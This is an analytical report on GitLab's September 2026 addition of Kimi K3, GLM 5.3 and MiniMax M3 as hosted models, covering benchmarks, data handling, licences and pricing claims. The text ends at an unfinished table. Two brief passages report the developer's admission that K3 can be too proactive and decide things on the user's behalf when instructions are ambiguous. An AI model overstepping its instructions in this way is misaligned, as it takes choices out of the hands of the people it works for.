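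Long tasks can also delay training, because one attempt may take hours while others finish in minutes. Z.ai trained GLM 5.3 on attempts one at a time, so training didn't have to wait for the slowest in a batch. It also cut the records of very long attempts into condensed segments that the model could learn from separately.

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports large gains over GLM-5.2, although the base model is unchanged. The score on DeepSWE, with up to six hours for each run, rose from 46.2% to 66.9%. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, a harder successor to version 2.1, it rose from 4.6% to 28.3%. Z.ai averaged this figure over three attempts at each task, with a limit of 600 agent turns and ten hours per attempt. The rise on the older Terminal-Bench 2.1 was smaller, from 81.0% to 88.2%, but that test leaves little room for improvement, as K3, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all score between 88.0% and 88.8%.

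Z.ai also advertised a 50% improvement over GLM-5.2 on its in-house Code Bench. GLM 5.3 completed 34.5% of the tasks, compared with 29.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 39.5% for Claude Fable 5. This is the weakest of these results because Z.ai was testing its own model on a private benchmark, though to its credit it reported a score below Claude Fable 5's.

GLM 5.3 roughly equals K3 on public coding tests, with about a quarter of the parameters. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert concludes that the scores are genuine, though he had wondered whether such models could be as good as they look. He thinks Z.ai probably cares somewhat more about public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic do, partly because the scores affect its share price. He also says that many companies buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. His main reservation is that GLM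 5.3 is probably a narrower model than its American rivals, strong in coding agents and less so elsewhere.

Lambert also says that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic often take months. A table of models on sale in August therefore compares Z.ai's latest work with American work that was already some months old. This matters for judging who is ahead in research, but not for GitLab customers, who can only choose among released models.

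Later independent tests support the idea that GLM 5.3 is narrow. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) vs. Kimi K3 (Max)* reports that GLM 5.3 scored 41.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and K3 scored 12.6%, or about 28 and eight of the 66 tasks. K3 leads by 26.9% to 17.9% on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions, and by 22.0% to 11.2% on GDP.pdf, which asks questions about long professional documents. K3 has an advantage on GDP.pdf because it can see images of the pages, while GLM 5.3 gets only the extracted text. Terminal-Bench is the closest of these tests to repairing a pipeline, so its result should matter most to GitLab's customers.

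All of these scores come from the highest reasoning effort. On the November version of the index, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3* gives the model 32 points at maximum effort and 23 at low effort. GLM 5.3 is therefore considerably weaker when a company offers it at a low setting, though the name is the same.

### Why Kimi K3 rose from 57 to 60

K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index in July. In August, GLM 5.3 scored 60, and reports described it as level with K3, which by then also stood at 60. Techmeme's *Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with max reasoning scores 60* shows that the August comparison came from Artificial Analysis rather than from Z.ai, the model's developer.

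The extra three points are not evidence that K3 itself improved, because the index changed in between. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade three of its tests and adopted a corrected version of the banking test. It said that most models moved by less than a point and that the largest rise was 2.7 points. Allowing for rounding, K3's rise could have been as small as 2.1 points, so the update can explain all of it, but only if K3 was among the models that gained most. Other models' scores also rose over the summer, with GLM-5.2 going from 51 to 53 and Fable 5 from 60 in June to 62 in August.

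Artificial Analysis (2026) kept revising the index. In September it dropped a science test that had become too easy and added harder tasks with more private questions. By November, GLM 5.3's score had fallen from 60 to 32 on a much harder index. Scores are therefore comparable only within the same version. M3's 44 and K3's 57 both come from the version used in June and July, so K3 was clearly the stronger model. M3's 44 is not directly comparable with GLM 5.3's 60, although the gap is too wide for the August update to explain much of it.

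In the table below, "developer" marks results that the makers reported for their own models. The independent results all come from Artificial Analysis. A dash means the model has no comparable result for that test.

| Origin of the figure | Measure | MiniMax M3 | Kimi K3 | GLM 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Launch | 1 June | 16 July | 14 August |
| Developer | Total parameters | about 428 billion | 2.8 trillion | 753 billion |
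| Developer | Parameters used per token | about 23 billion | 104 billion | 40 billion |
| Developer | Inputs | text, images, video | text, images, video | text |
| Developer | SWE-Bench Pro | 59.0% | – | – |
| Developer | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 66.0% | 88.3% | 88.2% |
| Developer | DeepSWE | – | 67.5% | 66.9% |
| Developer | Terminal-Bench 3.0 | – | – | 28.3% |
| Independent | Intelligence Index, June and July | 44 | 57 | – |
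| Independent | Intelligence Index, August | – | 60 | 60 |
| Independent | Terminal-Bench 4.0, November | – | 12.6% | 41.9% |
| Independent | HLE-Diamond, November | – | 26.9% | 17.9% |
| Independent | GDP.pdf, November | – | 22.0% | 11.2% |

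## 17 September 2026: what GitLab added and who runs the models

From 17 September, GitLab's customers no longer needed their own graphics processors to use Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 or MiniMax M3. GitLab supplies all three as GitLab-managed models, which customers could select from a menu on GitLab.com or on their own installations. GitLab made none of them a default, so a customer's agents kept using the same models as before unless somebody changed the setting.

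GitLab suggested K3 or GLM 5.3 for hard tasks, such as a long refactor, in which an agent reworks existing code without changing what the program does. It suggested M3 for high-volume routine work. It also argued that slow approvals make companies overspend. In regulated companies, every model and the infrastructure under it must pass security and compliance reviews, so many teams get one model approved and use it for everything. If they chose it for their hardest work, they pay its price for the easy work too.

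GitLab's claims about quality are vague. It first says that K3 or GLM 5.3 "outperformed comparable frontier models in internal testing and costs less per call". Further down, it claims only that K3 beat the default model, at a slightly higher price per call, and that GLM 5.3 performed strongly. GitLab gave no scores and did not describe the tasks, and "comparable" could mean almost any closed model on its list.

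### Where customers can use them

According to the mid-November documentation, GitLab offers the three models in Agentic Chat and in a category called "all other agents". The models are not available in four features: the Code Review Flow, the Security Review Flow, a scan for security flaws in a program's business logic, and a flow that recommends reviewers for a change.

Most American models are missing from the same places, so these models' origin doesn't explain their absence. Only five of the 46 models can run the Code Review Flow: three versions of Claude Sonnet and two GPT models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra are not among them, though both are far more expensive than MiniMax M3. GitLab probably tunes these flows to a few models and tests them only on those. Customers lose little money from the restriction in code review, which has a flat rate.

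Moonshot AI warns that K3's output becomes unstable if a user switches to it mid-conversation, because the model relies on its own earlier reasoning. A developer who starts with Claude and turns to K3 when the problem gets difficult may do better to open a new chat. Moonshot also admits that K3 can be too proactive and make decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, and advises developers to include explicit limits in the instructions.

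### What administrators control

On GitLab.com, the owner of a customer's top-level group chooses a default model for each feature, and the choice applies to every project under that group. Administrators do the same for a company's own installation. They can also list which models are allowed in the chat.

The "optional" models were available without anyone having to switch them on, so a company that wants to keep the Chinese models out of its chat has to use these settings. A week before the announcement, GitLab's *Model selection* said that users could choose any GitLab-managed model unless an administrator restricted the list. By November, GitLab had tightened this so that if an administrator picks a specific default for the chat, users can't change it unless the administrator also allows other models. If the administrator leaves the setting at "GitLab default", users can still choose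 any GitLab-managed model, including K3, GLM 5.3 and M3.

The list also covers outside coding tools that reach models through GitLab, such as OpenCode. If one of them requests a model that is not on the list, GitLab refuses with a 403 ("forbidden") error. Some tools use more than one model, so administrators can miss one. Claude Code, for example, uses a smaller model for background jobs, and that model must be listed separately. A new restriction can take up to an hour to reach a tool that is already connected, because the tool's access credential stays valid for that long.

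If a customer chooses a specific model and it becomes unavailable, GitLab does not switch to another one. The feature stops working until the model returns or an administrator picks a replacement. Customers who stay on the GitLab default avoid this, but GitLab may change the model without telling them. A bank that has to record which model was used on its code would probably prefer the risk of an outage to an unannounced change.

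### The path of a request

Suppose a developer at a company with its own GitLab server asks the chat why a job failed, and the administrator has set the chat to GLM 5.3. GitLab's *AI-assisted features architecture* describes most of the route:

1. The developer's browser connects to Workhorse, the program that receives traffic for the GitLab server. Workhorse checks with the main GitLab application that the developer may use the agent.
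2. Workhorse passes the question to the Duo Workflow Service, which GitLab runs in the cloud and which directs the agent.
3. The service prepares a call to the model. GitLab's AI Gateway directs it to Fireworks AI.
4. Fireworks runs GLM 5.3 on its processors and returns the model's output, in this case a request for the job's log.
5. The service sends that request back to Workhorse, which fetches the log with the developer's own access rights and returns it.
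6. The next call carries the question and the log to Fireworks. Steps 4 to 6 repeat until the model produces an answer, which travels back through Workhorse to the browser.

The company's code leaves its own server at step 5. Workhorse opened the connection and does all the fetching, so GitLab's service never connects into the company's network, and this also works behind a firewall that blocks requests from outside. From step 5 on, GitLab and Fireworks both handle the text of whatever the agent has opened, but they don't receive the rest of the code. Nothing on this route goes to Z.ai. GitLab's June list of sub-processors, the companies that handle customers' data on its behalf, includes Fireworks but no Chinese model developer.

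GitLab tries to remove passwords and access keys before they reach a model. It uses Gitleaks, a program that detects such secrets, to scan the files and logs an agent retrieves, and cuts out what it finds. But according to GitLab's documentation on data usage, the scan does not run when someone uses Duo Chat through the web interface. Secrets in a configuration file that a developer pastes there could therefore reach the model.

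GitLab's announcement says that GitLab-managed models run "entirely within GitLab's environment". That is loose wording at best, since the same text names Fireworks as the host of all three. Fireworks is a separate American company that runs models, mostly open-weight ones, for other firms. It also reaches customers through larger clouds. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) describes how Microsoft handles purchasing, identity and billing while Fireworks supplies the computing.

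Customers can't choose where their requests are routed or where the model runs. GitLab's *AI Gateway* says that requests from GitLab.com nearly always go to a gateway in the eastern United States. Requests from other installations go to whichever gateway in North America, Europe or Asia responds fastest, and GitLab warns that the service "is not a data residency solution". The model may run in a different place from the gateway. GitLab's sub-processor list places Fireworks in the United States and the European Union. Fireworks sells access to K3 on machines only in the United States for 10% more, but GitLab has not said whether it buys that version. GitLab's public terms therefore give no guarantee to a company that must keep its code in Europe or in the United States.

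### What the host keeps

GitLab has a zero data retention policy with Fireworks, which discards the model's input and output as soon as it has delivered the response. Fireworks doesn't keep a copy to check for abuse either. Hosts of AI models often keep one for a time to investigate customers who use a model for fraud or hacking.

The announcement leaves out an exception. GitLab turns on prompt caching by default, and the host may then hold the text in memory for several minutes, according to Fireworks' page for Kimi K3. Nothing goes to permanent storage, so the exception is harmless for most companies, but the announcement's "immediately" is true only for customers who turn caching off. Administrators can do so for a whole group or installation. Their agents would then respond more slowly. The price in credits would stay the same because GitLab charges by the call, so GitLab would bear the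 extra expense.

The policy also applies only to Fireworks. GitLab itself keeps the history of chats and agent sessions so that users can return to them and, on GitLab.com, to detect abuse. If an administrator agrees to share usage data, GitLab logs the full text of prompts and answers. It says it uses these logs to improve and debug the service, not to train models.

Several of the best closed models have weaker data-retention terms. In its November list, GitLab marks 14 models as subject to "limited vendor-side data retention": every version of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos on offer, and every GPT model from GPT-5.5 onwards. This applies to some models even when Amazon or Google hosts them. GitLab doesn't say there how long vendors keep the data. In an older copy of its data-usage page, GitLab promised zero retention with Anthropic, Amazon and Google as well as Fireworks, so the terms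 for closed models have become less strict as the models have grown more capable.

A company whose rules forbid any retention by the vendor can use Kimi K3, with caching off, but not Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. The default model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the recent Claude Opus and Gemini models are not marked as retaining data. Retention is therefore a reason to choose K3 over some of its strongest rivals, but not over the default.

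### How GitLab vets a host

Before it hires a host, GitLab reviews the host's controls on access and data, its penetration tests (in which hired attackers try to break in) and how it fixes the weaknesses they find. GitLab also wants evidence from outside auditors, such as a SOC 2 Type 2 report or a current ISO 27001 certificate. For a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an auditor checks whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security.

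As of April, GitLab's vendor guidelines were stricter than the announcement and required both documents. The difference doesn't matter for Fireworks, because Fireworks AI's *The right model for every task* lists both among the company's credentials. The guidelines also required hosts to promise by contract not to train models on customers' private data, and to let customers own their inputs and, as far as the law allows, the outputs.

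These checks cover the host's security, so certifying Fireworks' access controls does not assess the code that M3 writes. GitLab's guidelines also require model developers to show that they have taken steps against bias and potential harms in their training data. GitLab also considers a developer's record, funding, affiliations and countries of operation. It exempts models that it only supports for self-hosting, so the Chinese models it added in September had to pass this review, but those it added in May did not. GitLab has not published its assessment of Moonshot, Z.ai or MiniMax.

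Customers who want warning of such additions have to watch the documentation. Under GitLab's *AI Continuity Plan*, GitLab gives customers 30 days' notice of a new AI vendor, during which they can object. It doesn't have to give notice when it switches to a different model from an existing vendor, unless something else important changes in how it handles their data. Fireworks was already a vendor because it hosts Codestral, a model for code suggestions. By that rule, GitLab could add three models from three Chinese companies without giving 30 days' notice, since the company that receives the data had not changed.

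### What it takes to hold Kimi K3

The main benefit of hosting is that customers don't have to buy or rent the machines. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noted on the day of release that Kimi K3's published weights take up 1.56 terabytes. That is somewhat more than four bits per parameter, because the compressed format also stores scaling factors and some parts of the model probably stay at higher precision.

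All of it has to sit in the memory of the graphics processors, also called accelerators. Dividing 1,560 GB by the 141 GB of an Nvidia H200 gives 11.06, so 11 cards are just too few and the minimum is 12, which means two machines of eight. The same sum for the other two models, at about eight bits per parameter, gives much smaller numbers:

| Model | Size of the weights | H200s needed to hold them | Machines of eight |
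|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,560 GB | 12 | 2 |
| GLM 5.3 | about 753 GB | 6 | 1 |
| MiniMax M3 | about 428 GB | 4 | 1 |

NVIDIA tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on eight GB300 accelerators, which are newer cards with more memory (288 GB each). Six of them would be enough to hold the model's weights.

Each conversation needs memory in addition to the weights. Two H200 machines have 2,256 GB, which leaves 696 GB after loading the weights. A conversation of a million tokens takes 22.9 GiB, so at most 28 would fit, and fewer in practice because the calculations also take up memory. Speed is another problem. Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* reports that Moonshot recommends a cluster of 64 or more accelerators. Fireworks has an obvious interest in making self-hosting sound hard, but *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of the vLLM software, also lists difficulties in serving the model,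 including splitting the work so that some processors read incoming text while others generate the output.

At the $2.60 an hour that GMI Cloud advertised for an H200, two machines cost about $30,400 a month and 64 cards about $121,500. A customer that runs K3 itself still owes GitLab 12.5 cents per call, while GitLab's hosted version costs about 55 cents per call. Renting two machines costs less than using the hosted version above around 72,000 calls a month, and renting 64 cards costs less above around 286,000. The five developers in the earlier example would make far fewer calls than either threshold.

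Fireworks charges the same token prices for K3 as Moonshot, its developer. A host that paid nothing for the model would probably charge less than the developer, so the licence may have something to do with the matching prices.

### Three licences

All three licences set conditions for businesses, and these differ a good deal.

**Kimi K3.** Moonshot AI's licence grants nearly everything the permissive MIT licence does, but adds a condition for companies that sell access to models. It calls this "Model as a Service" and defines it as giving others access to a model in a way that lets them meaningfully control the inputs, the parameters or the training data. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months, whether or not the revenue comes from K3, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can use K3 commercially. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*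 calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it. The Indian Express points out that Meta's Llama licence requires a commercial agreement only above 700 million monthly users.

Fireworks fits the definition because it sells both access to K3 and the means to retrain it. It is also almost certainly above the threshold. The company says it serves trillions of tokens a day, and two trillion at five cents per million would bring in about $36 million a year. So it needs Moonshot's agreement. Fireworks advertises "commercial agreements with leading open model labs" without naming the labs, whereas its American competitor Together AI has announced a partnership with Moonshot. The evidence for a Fireworks deal is circumstantial. Fireworks offered K3 on the day the weights came out, and its page for the model dates from 19 July, eight days earlier.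 If there is a deal and it includes a share of the revenue, that would explain the matching prices, but this is a guess.

GitLab does not appear to have to sign an agreement. The licence exempts products that only embed the model in particular features, and companies that only relay requests to a model someone else hosts. GitLab's agents fit the first exemption. OpenCode and other outside tools fit it less well, because their users can send K3 any request through GitLab's gateway, which looks much more like selling access to a model. But GitLab only relays those requests to Fireworks, so the second exemption should cover them.

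The licence also requires any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display "Kimi K3" prominently in its interface. GitLab's revenue is well above that level, and the exemptions for embedding and relaying don't cover this requirement. However, GitLab never obtains a copy of the weights, so it may not count as a licensee. The licence also waives the requirement for anyone who uses K3 through one of Moonshot's "certified inference partners", but whether Fireworks is one is not public. This makes little practical difference, because GitLab's menu already shows the model's name.

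**GLM 5.3.** Z.ai's licence is the easiest for both companies. In *GLM-5.3*, the Italian firm noze goes through the licence and finds the MIT terms almost word for word, with one added condition. A company that sells access to models must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion over 12 months. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The exemptions for embedding and relaying are the same as in Moonshot's licence. The condition is aimed at the biggest cloud companies and fits with the safety worries that had led Z.ai to delay the weights. Fireworks' revenue is far below $10 billion, so neither it nor GitLab should have to do more than include the usual copyright notice.

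**MiniMax M3** has the most demanding licence. MiniMax gives free permission only for non-commercial use. Anyone who uses M3 commercially must display "Built with MiniMax M3" on a website, in the interface or in the documentation. If the products that use M3 earn more than $20 million a year, the company must also get written authorisation from MiniMax beforehand. Otherwise, one email to MiniMax is enough.

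Unlike the other two licences, M3's has no exemption for embedding or relaying. Its definition of commercial use covers paid products that "utilize, incorporate, or rely on" the model, and commercial use of other providers' interfaces to it. Fireworks clearly falls under this definition. On a literal reading, GitLab does too, since it sells a product that relies on M3 and reaches the model through Fireworks' interface. One could argue that GitLab needs no licence because it never copies the weights, or that MiniMax's agreement with Fireworks covers Fireworks' customers. One user complained on the model's Hugging Face page that the definition is ambiguous and that, on a strict reading, almost everything needs permission. Most of the others in the discussion thanked MiniMax for improving on its previous licence. GitLab's announcement names M3 several times but doesn't contain the words "Built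 with MiniMax M3".

| Licence | Fireworks AI | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Needs an agreement with Moonshot | No agreement needed; may have to display the name |
| GLM 5.3 | No review, as its revenue is too low | No review, as it only embeds and relays |
| MiniMax M3 | Needs authorisation and must display the notice | Possibly the same, on a literal reading |

M3's licence also has a list of prohibited uses, which bars anyone from using the model, or letting others use it, to support "any military purpose". A defence contractor that picks M3 for routine pipeline repairs could be in breach, and GitLab does not mention the ban in its announcement. K3's licence has no such ban and requires only that users obey the law.

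Fireworks' terms with Moonshot and MiniMax are not public, and neither are GitLab's terms with Fireworks, so outsiders can't tell what GitLab pays or whether it has machines reserved for its customers. GitLab also hasn't announced what reasoning effort it runs the models at. That setting may matter more to a developer using GLM 5.3 than anything in the licence, because the model scores much lower at low effort than at maximum.

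## What "up to four times more calls per credit" compares

GitLab did not say which closed models it was comparing against when it promised up to four times more calls per credit, but it did publish rates for the three new models and its default model. At the list price of $1 per credit, a call costs 55 cents with Kimi K3 (1.82 calls per credit), 50 cents with the default (2 calls), 20 cents with GLM 5.3 (5 calls) and 12.5 cents with MiniMax M3 (8 calls). Customers that buy a commitment pool at a discount pay less for all four in the same proportion.

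### The default model in September

The announcement doesn't name the default model. GitLab's documentation of 10 September, a week earlier, lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the default for the chat, the Security Review Flow and "all other agents". Only the Code Review Flow used the newer Claude Sonnet 5. The prices also suggest that the announcement means Sonnet 4.6. In GitLab's price list of 9 September, one credit buys 2 calls to Sonnet 4.6, which is the announcement's figure for the default, and 3.2 calls to Sonnet 5.

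The table shows how many calls each new model gives for every call to Sonnet 4.6 or to either of two more expensive Claude models. A figure below 1 means the new model gives fewer calls per credit.

| New model | Price per call | Against Claude Sonnet 4.6 (50 cents) | Against Claude Opus 4.8 (91 cents) | Against Claude Fable 5 ($1.67) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 55 cents | 0.91 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
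| GLM 5.3 | 20 cents | 2.5 | 4.5 | 8.3 |
| MiniMax M3 | 12.5 cents | 4.0 | 7.3 | 13.3 |

Comparing with Sonnet 4.6 makes MiniMax M3's advantage look larger than comparing with the chat's earlier model would. MiniMax M3 gives only 1.2 times as many calls as Claude Haiku 4.5, which the chat used early in 2026 at 15 cents a call. By July, GitLab had made Sonnet 4.6 the default for every agent feature, which more than tripled the default price of a chat call.

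Sonnet 5 was also cheaper than the default, at 31 cents a call, and GitLab had offered it since June. A customer could get 60% more calls per credit by switching from one Claude Sonnet to the next, without touching an open-weight model. Measured against Sonnet 5, M3 gives 2.5 times as many calls, GLM 5.3 about 1.6 times as many, and K3 little more than half as many. (By mid-November, GitLab had moved most features to Claude Sonnet 5.5, which has the same rate as Sonnet 5.)

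### Which pair of models gives four

The announcement contains only four rates, and the only two of them with a ratio of four are M3's 8 and the default's 2. That makes M3 against Sonnet 4.6 the likeliest source of the claim. On this reading, "four times more" means four times as many. But several other pairs in the September price list come close:

| New model | Closed model | Calls per credit | Ratio |
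|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 or 4.6 | 8 and 2 | 4.0 |
| GLM 5.3 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 and 1.2 | 4.2 |
| GLM 5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 | 5 and 1.1 | 4.5 |
| GLM 5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol, up to 272,000 tokens | 5 and 1.33 | 3.8 |
| Kimi K3 | GPT-6 Astra, up to 272,000 tokens | 1.82 and 0.54 | 3.4 |

The figure could compare GLM 5.3 with Claude Opus, since GitLab recommends both for hard tasks. But the ratio for most versions of Opus would be 4.5, and a company advertising its prices probably wouldn't round that down to four.

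On calls of ordinary length, Kimi K3 can't give four times as many calls per credit as GPT-6 Astra. The announcement is easy to misread on this point because it recommends K3 or GLM 5.3 for hard tasks and M3 for routine ones, then advertises up to four times more calls "either way". K3 exceeds four times only on very long calls, because Astra's rate drops to 0.31 calls per credit above 272,000 tokens, while GitLab lists a single rate for K3 at any length. K3 then gives 5.9 times as many calls. M3 and GLM 5.3 also have a single rate, so all three are relatively cheap for an agent that has read a great deal of code.

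M3 gives about 15 times as many calls per credit as GPT-6 Astra, and about 26 times as many when the calls are very long, so "up to four times" isn't the largest difference in the price list either. GitLab could have advertised those figures, but few customers would accept M3 as comparable to GPT-6 Astra. The fourfold figure therefore depends on what counts as "comparable", a term GitLab never defines.

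(In GitLab's German version of the announcement, the number of new models is given as four in two places, probably because an earlier draft included another one. A fourth model would be unlikely to change the sum, since GitLab sold no model at more than 8 calls per credit.)

### What Kimi K3 costs less than

The announcement also says that K3 or GLM 5.3 "costs less per call" than comparable frontier models. The claim covers both models in the German translation, GitLab's *Preis-Leistung mit Open-Weight-Modellen optimieren* (2026), and the French translation, GitLab's *Modèles open weight hébergés* (2026), although the singular verb in English could refer to GLM 5.3 alone.

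For K3 it is true only against the more expensive closed models. On 10 September, customers could choose from 29 closed models for their agents. K3 costs less per call than ten of them: five versions of Claude Opus, two of Claude Fable, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. It costs more than 18 others, including every Claude Sonnet. (The price list had no rate for the remaining one, GPT-5.1.)

So GitLab seems to use "comparable" in two senses. Its claim that K3 costs less holds only if the comparable models are Opus and others in its price class, but its promise of up to four times more calls probably uses Sonnet 4.6 as the comparison. Compared with Opus, K3 gives a customer 1.5 to 1.7 times as many calls per credit, and GLM 5.3 gives a little over four times as many. Compared with Sonnet 4.6, M3 gives four times as many and K3 gives fewer.

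### Closed models at the same price

MiniMax M3's price of 8 calls per credit matched that of three closed models that customers could already select for their agents in early September: GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.6 Luna. Another five closed models gave 6.7 calls per credit, or 15 cents per call: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and three versions of Gemini Flash. Before GitLab added GLM 5.3, it already offered eight closed models that cost less per call.

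GLM 5.3 filled a gap in the list, which had nothing between 6.7 and 3.3 calls per credit. GitLab has said its promotional rate for the three Gemini models will end on 31 December. They will then go to about 3.3 calls per credit, or 30 cents a call, so GLM 5.3 will compare better with them on price.

A team that wanted calls at 12.5 cents therefore didn't need to wait for M3. It would need another reason to choose M3, such as better results, the million-token window or the data-retention terms (GitLab warns of limited retention by the vendor for some models, including GPT-5.6 Luna). GitLab's advice on saving money doesn't mention M3. Its documentation has long recommended starting with a cheap model, testing it thoroughly and upgrading only where it falls short. In both September and mid-November, the only two examples it gave were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini.

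### The same price with and without the hardware

GitLab charges the same rate per call for hosted M3 as for self-hosted models. A company that runs M3 itself must also pay for the graphics processors, so self-hosting costs more at any volume of calls.

Self-hosting GLM 5.3 does save money on each call, which costs 12.5 cents instead of the 20 cents for a hosted call. At a saving of 7.5 cents per call, renting a machine with eight H200 processors for about $15,200 a month breaks even at roughly 200,000 calls a month.

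It's hard to see how both 12.5-cent prices could reflect costs. Either GitLab charges nothing extra for computing when it hosts M3, or its fee for self-hosted models is well above what the rest of the platform costs to run. GitLab deliberately sells some calls cheaply. Its September price list described one group of 8-call models, including GPT-5 mini, as "subsidized", but M3 is not in that group in the November list. GitLab sets the price of a call as a commercial decision, and can change it even if the model costs the same to run.

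### "Outperformed comparable frontier models in internal testing"

A low price per call is of little use if the model does worse work, and GitLab makes no claim about test results for M3, the model that most likely produces the fourfold figure. It says only that it evaluates every new model against internal requirements. GitLab's firmest claim about quality is that K3 beats the default model, but K3 also costs more than the default. Its claims about GLM 5.3 are vaguer.

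GitLab left out the scores, the tasks, the names of the "comparable" models and the reasoning effort. It also didn't say whether "outperformed" means more correct solutions, more finished runs or faster runs.

GitLab had told customers more about other models that summer. GitLab (2026) reported in June, when it introduced Claude Sonnet 5, that the model was the first to complete every task in its evaluation suite, compared with 93.8% for Sonnet 4.6, and that it resolved 8.8% more issues. A month later, GitLab (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had resolved 93.3% of the benchmark tasks and Opus 4.8 had resolved 73.0%. It also gave 95th-percentile running times of 768 seconds for Opus 5, 785 for Opus 4.8 and 983 for Sonnet 4.6. One of the tasks it described was to give a command-line program a login method that developers can simulate in tests. The change touched five files, and several of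 the other models didn't attempt a fix.

"Outperformed" is hard to use without naming the measure. Opus 4.8 completed 100% of the tasks it attempted, the same as Opus 5, but only 73.0% of its solutions were correct, 20 percentage points below Opus 5.

Combining GitLab's figures doesn't show where K3 ranks either. In June, Sonnet 5 was supposedly the first model to complete every task, although Opus 4.8 was already on the platform. In July, Opus 4.8 also had a completion rate of 100%. GitLab may have changed the tasks in between, or slightly changed what it counts as "completed". The size of the suite is also unknown. A score of 93.8% could mean 15 of 16 tasks, though larger suites would also fit. With only 16 tasks, each would be worth about six percentage points.

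### How GitLab tests models

GitLab's handbook and issue tracker partly describe the method but not the results. According to the handbook as of January, GitLab writes a validation report on every model it evaluates. The report compares the model's response times with those of the models in use, including the slowest 5% and 1% of responses. It rates the cost as about the same as the current model's, two to five times as much, or more than that. For quality, it scores chat answers on readability, conciseness and correctness, and scores the model on code suggestions, explaining the root cause of a failure and repairing security flaws.

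The whole process should take five working days for an open model from an existing vendor. GitLab also has an urgent version, which allows two days for a basic check with prepared prompts and a look at the legal terms, two for full benchmarks, and one for the decision. More than three weeks passed between the release of GLM 5.3's weights and GitLab's announcement, so GitLab had time for either version. If it followed its handbook, it has a report with scores for all three models and chose not to publish them.

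GitLab has relied on the public SWE-bench problems to evaluate agents. Its *Claude 4.0 Sonnet Duo Workflow Rollout Plan*, from an earlier change of model, set three conditions. The new model had to score at least as well as its predecessor on 200 of the problems, fail to produce a patch no more often, and pass a "vibe check", a week of use by GitLab's own staff. This is a sensible way to decide whether to switch, but it is fairly coarse. With 200 problems and a score around 70%, chance alone can move the result by about six points in either direction.

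GitLab marked the plan confidential because it expected the comments to discuss metrics. GitLab therefore seems to have normally kept scores private, and the figures for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 may be the exceptions.

GitLab's *Eval coverage (and gaps) for Duo Workflow / Agentic Duo Chat*, an issue open in late 2025, records that the company could not yet evaluate any programming language other than Python, or the step in which a user clarifies an unclear task. Moonshot admits that K3 can go wrong at that step by making too many decisions without the user. GitLab has probably closed part of the language gap since then, because the login task in the July announcement involved "exported types", which suggests a language such as Go or TypeScript. GitLab has not said publicly whether it can now test the clarification step.

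By September, GitLab was planning a more useful comparison. GitLab's *Intelligent Model Selection* describes testing small and large candidate models on representative tasks for Duo Developer, one of the platform's agents, and measuring quality, speed and cost together. GitLab would use the results to automatically send each task to a suitable model. The detailed plan is confidential.

### What the testing claim supports

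K3 is probably better than Sonnet 4.6 at the work GitLab tested. GitLab had an interest in reporting that result, but little reason to invent it for a model that costs more than its default. Independent scores from July, which put K3 near Claude Opus 4.8, also make the result plausible. The win is modest, though, because Sonnet 5 also beat Sonnet 4.6 in GitLab's tests and costs 31 cents a call, compared with 55 cents for K3. A comparison of K3 with Sonnet 5, or with Opus 5 at 91 cents a call, would help customers choose, but GitLab published neither.

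Taken literally, GitLab's broader claim about "comparable frontier models" implies that K3 outperformed several of the ten models that cost more per call. Beating Opus 4.8 would be far more valuable than beating Sonnet 4.6, so GitLab would surely have named Opus 4.8 if K3 had clearly beaten it.

The same reasoning suggests some caution about GLM 5.3. If it had clearly beaten the default, Sonnet 4.6, GitLab could have advertised better work at two fifths of the price per call, a stronger selling point than anything in the announcement, but it compared only K3's work with the default's. This suggests that GLM 5.3 was close to Sonnet 4.6 or behind it on GitLab's tasks, though the evidence is weak because marketing copy leaves things out for many reasons. GLM 5.3 could still be the best value of the three.

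Readers can infer nothing about M3 except that it met GitLab's minimum. Customers can find out more by trying it on their own repairs and reviews of past work. Those who have neither bought a commitment pool nor agreed to on-demand charges can ask GitLab's sales team for free credits, which last 30 days.

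## From the price of a call to the cost of a finished task

A customer who gets eight calls for a credit instead of two saves money only if the cheaper model doesn't use up the difference in extra calls and failed attempts. GitLab has published the price of a call for the three open-weight models, but not how many calls they need for a job or how often they succeed at it. All three quantities go into the cost of finished work:

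expected cost per success = calls per attempt × price per call ÷ chance of success

The first two terms give the cost of one attempt, and the division accounts for retries. If each attempt has an 80% chance of success, a success takes 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average. At 50%, it takes two. The formula covers only work that GitLab charges by the call, not flat-rate features such as code review. On GitLab.com, a flow that breaks off costs nothing, so the failures counted here are mostly runs that finish but propose something useless.

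### Break-even points against the September default

A new model costs the same per success as the default when its number of calls, divided by the default's, equals the ratio of their prices (default to new) times the ratio of their success rates (new to default). With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 50 cents a call, the limits are:

| New model | Calls allowed for each call by the default, at equal success rates | The same, if the default succeeds 80% of the time and the new model 60% |
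|---|---|---|
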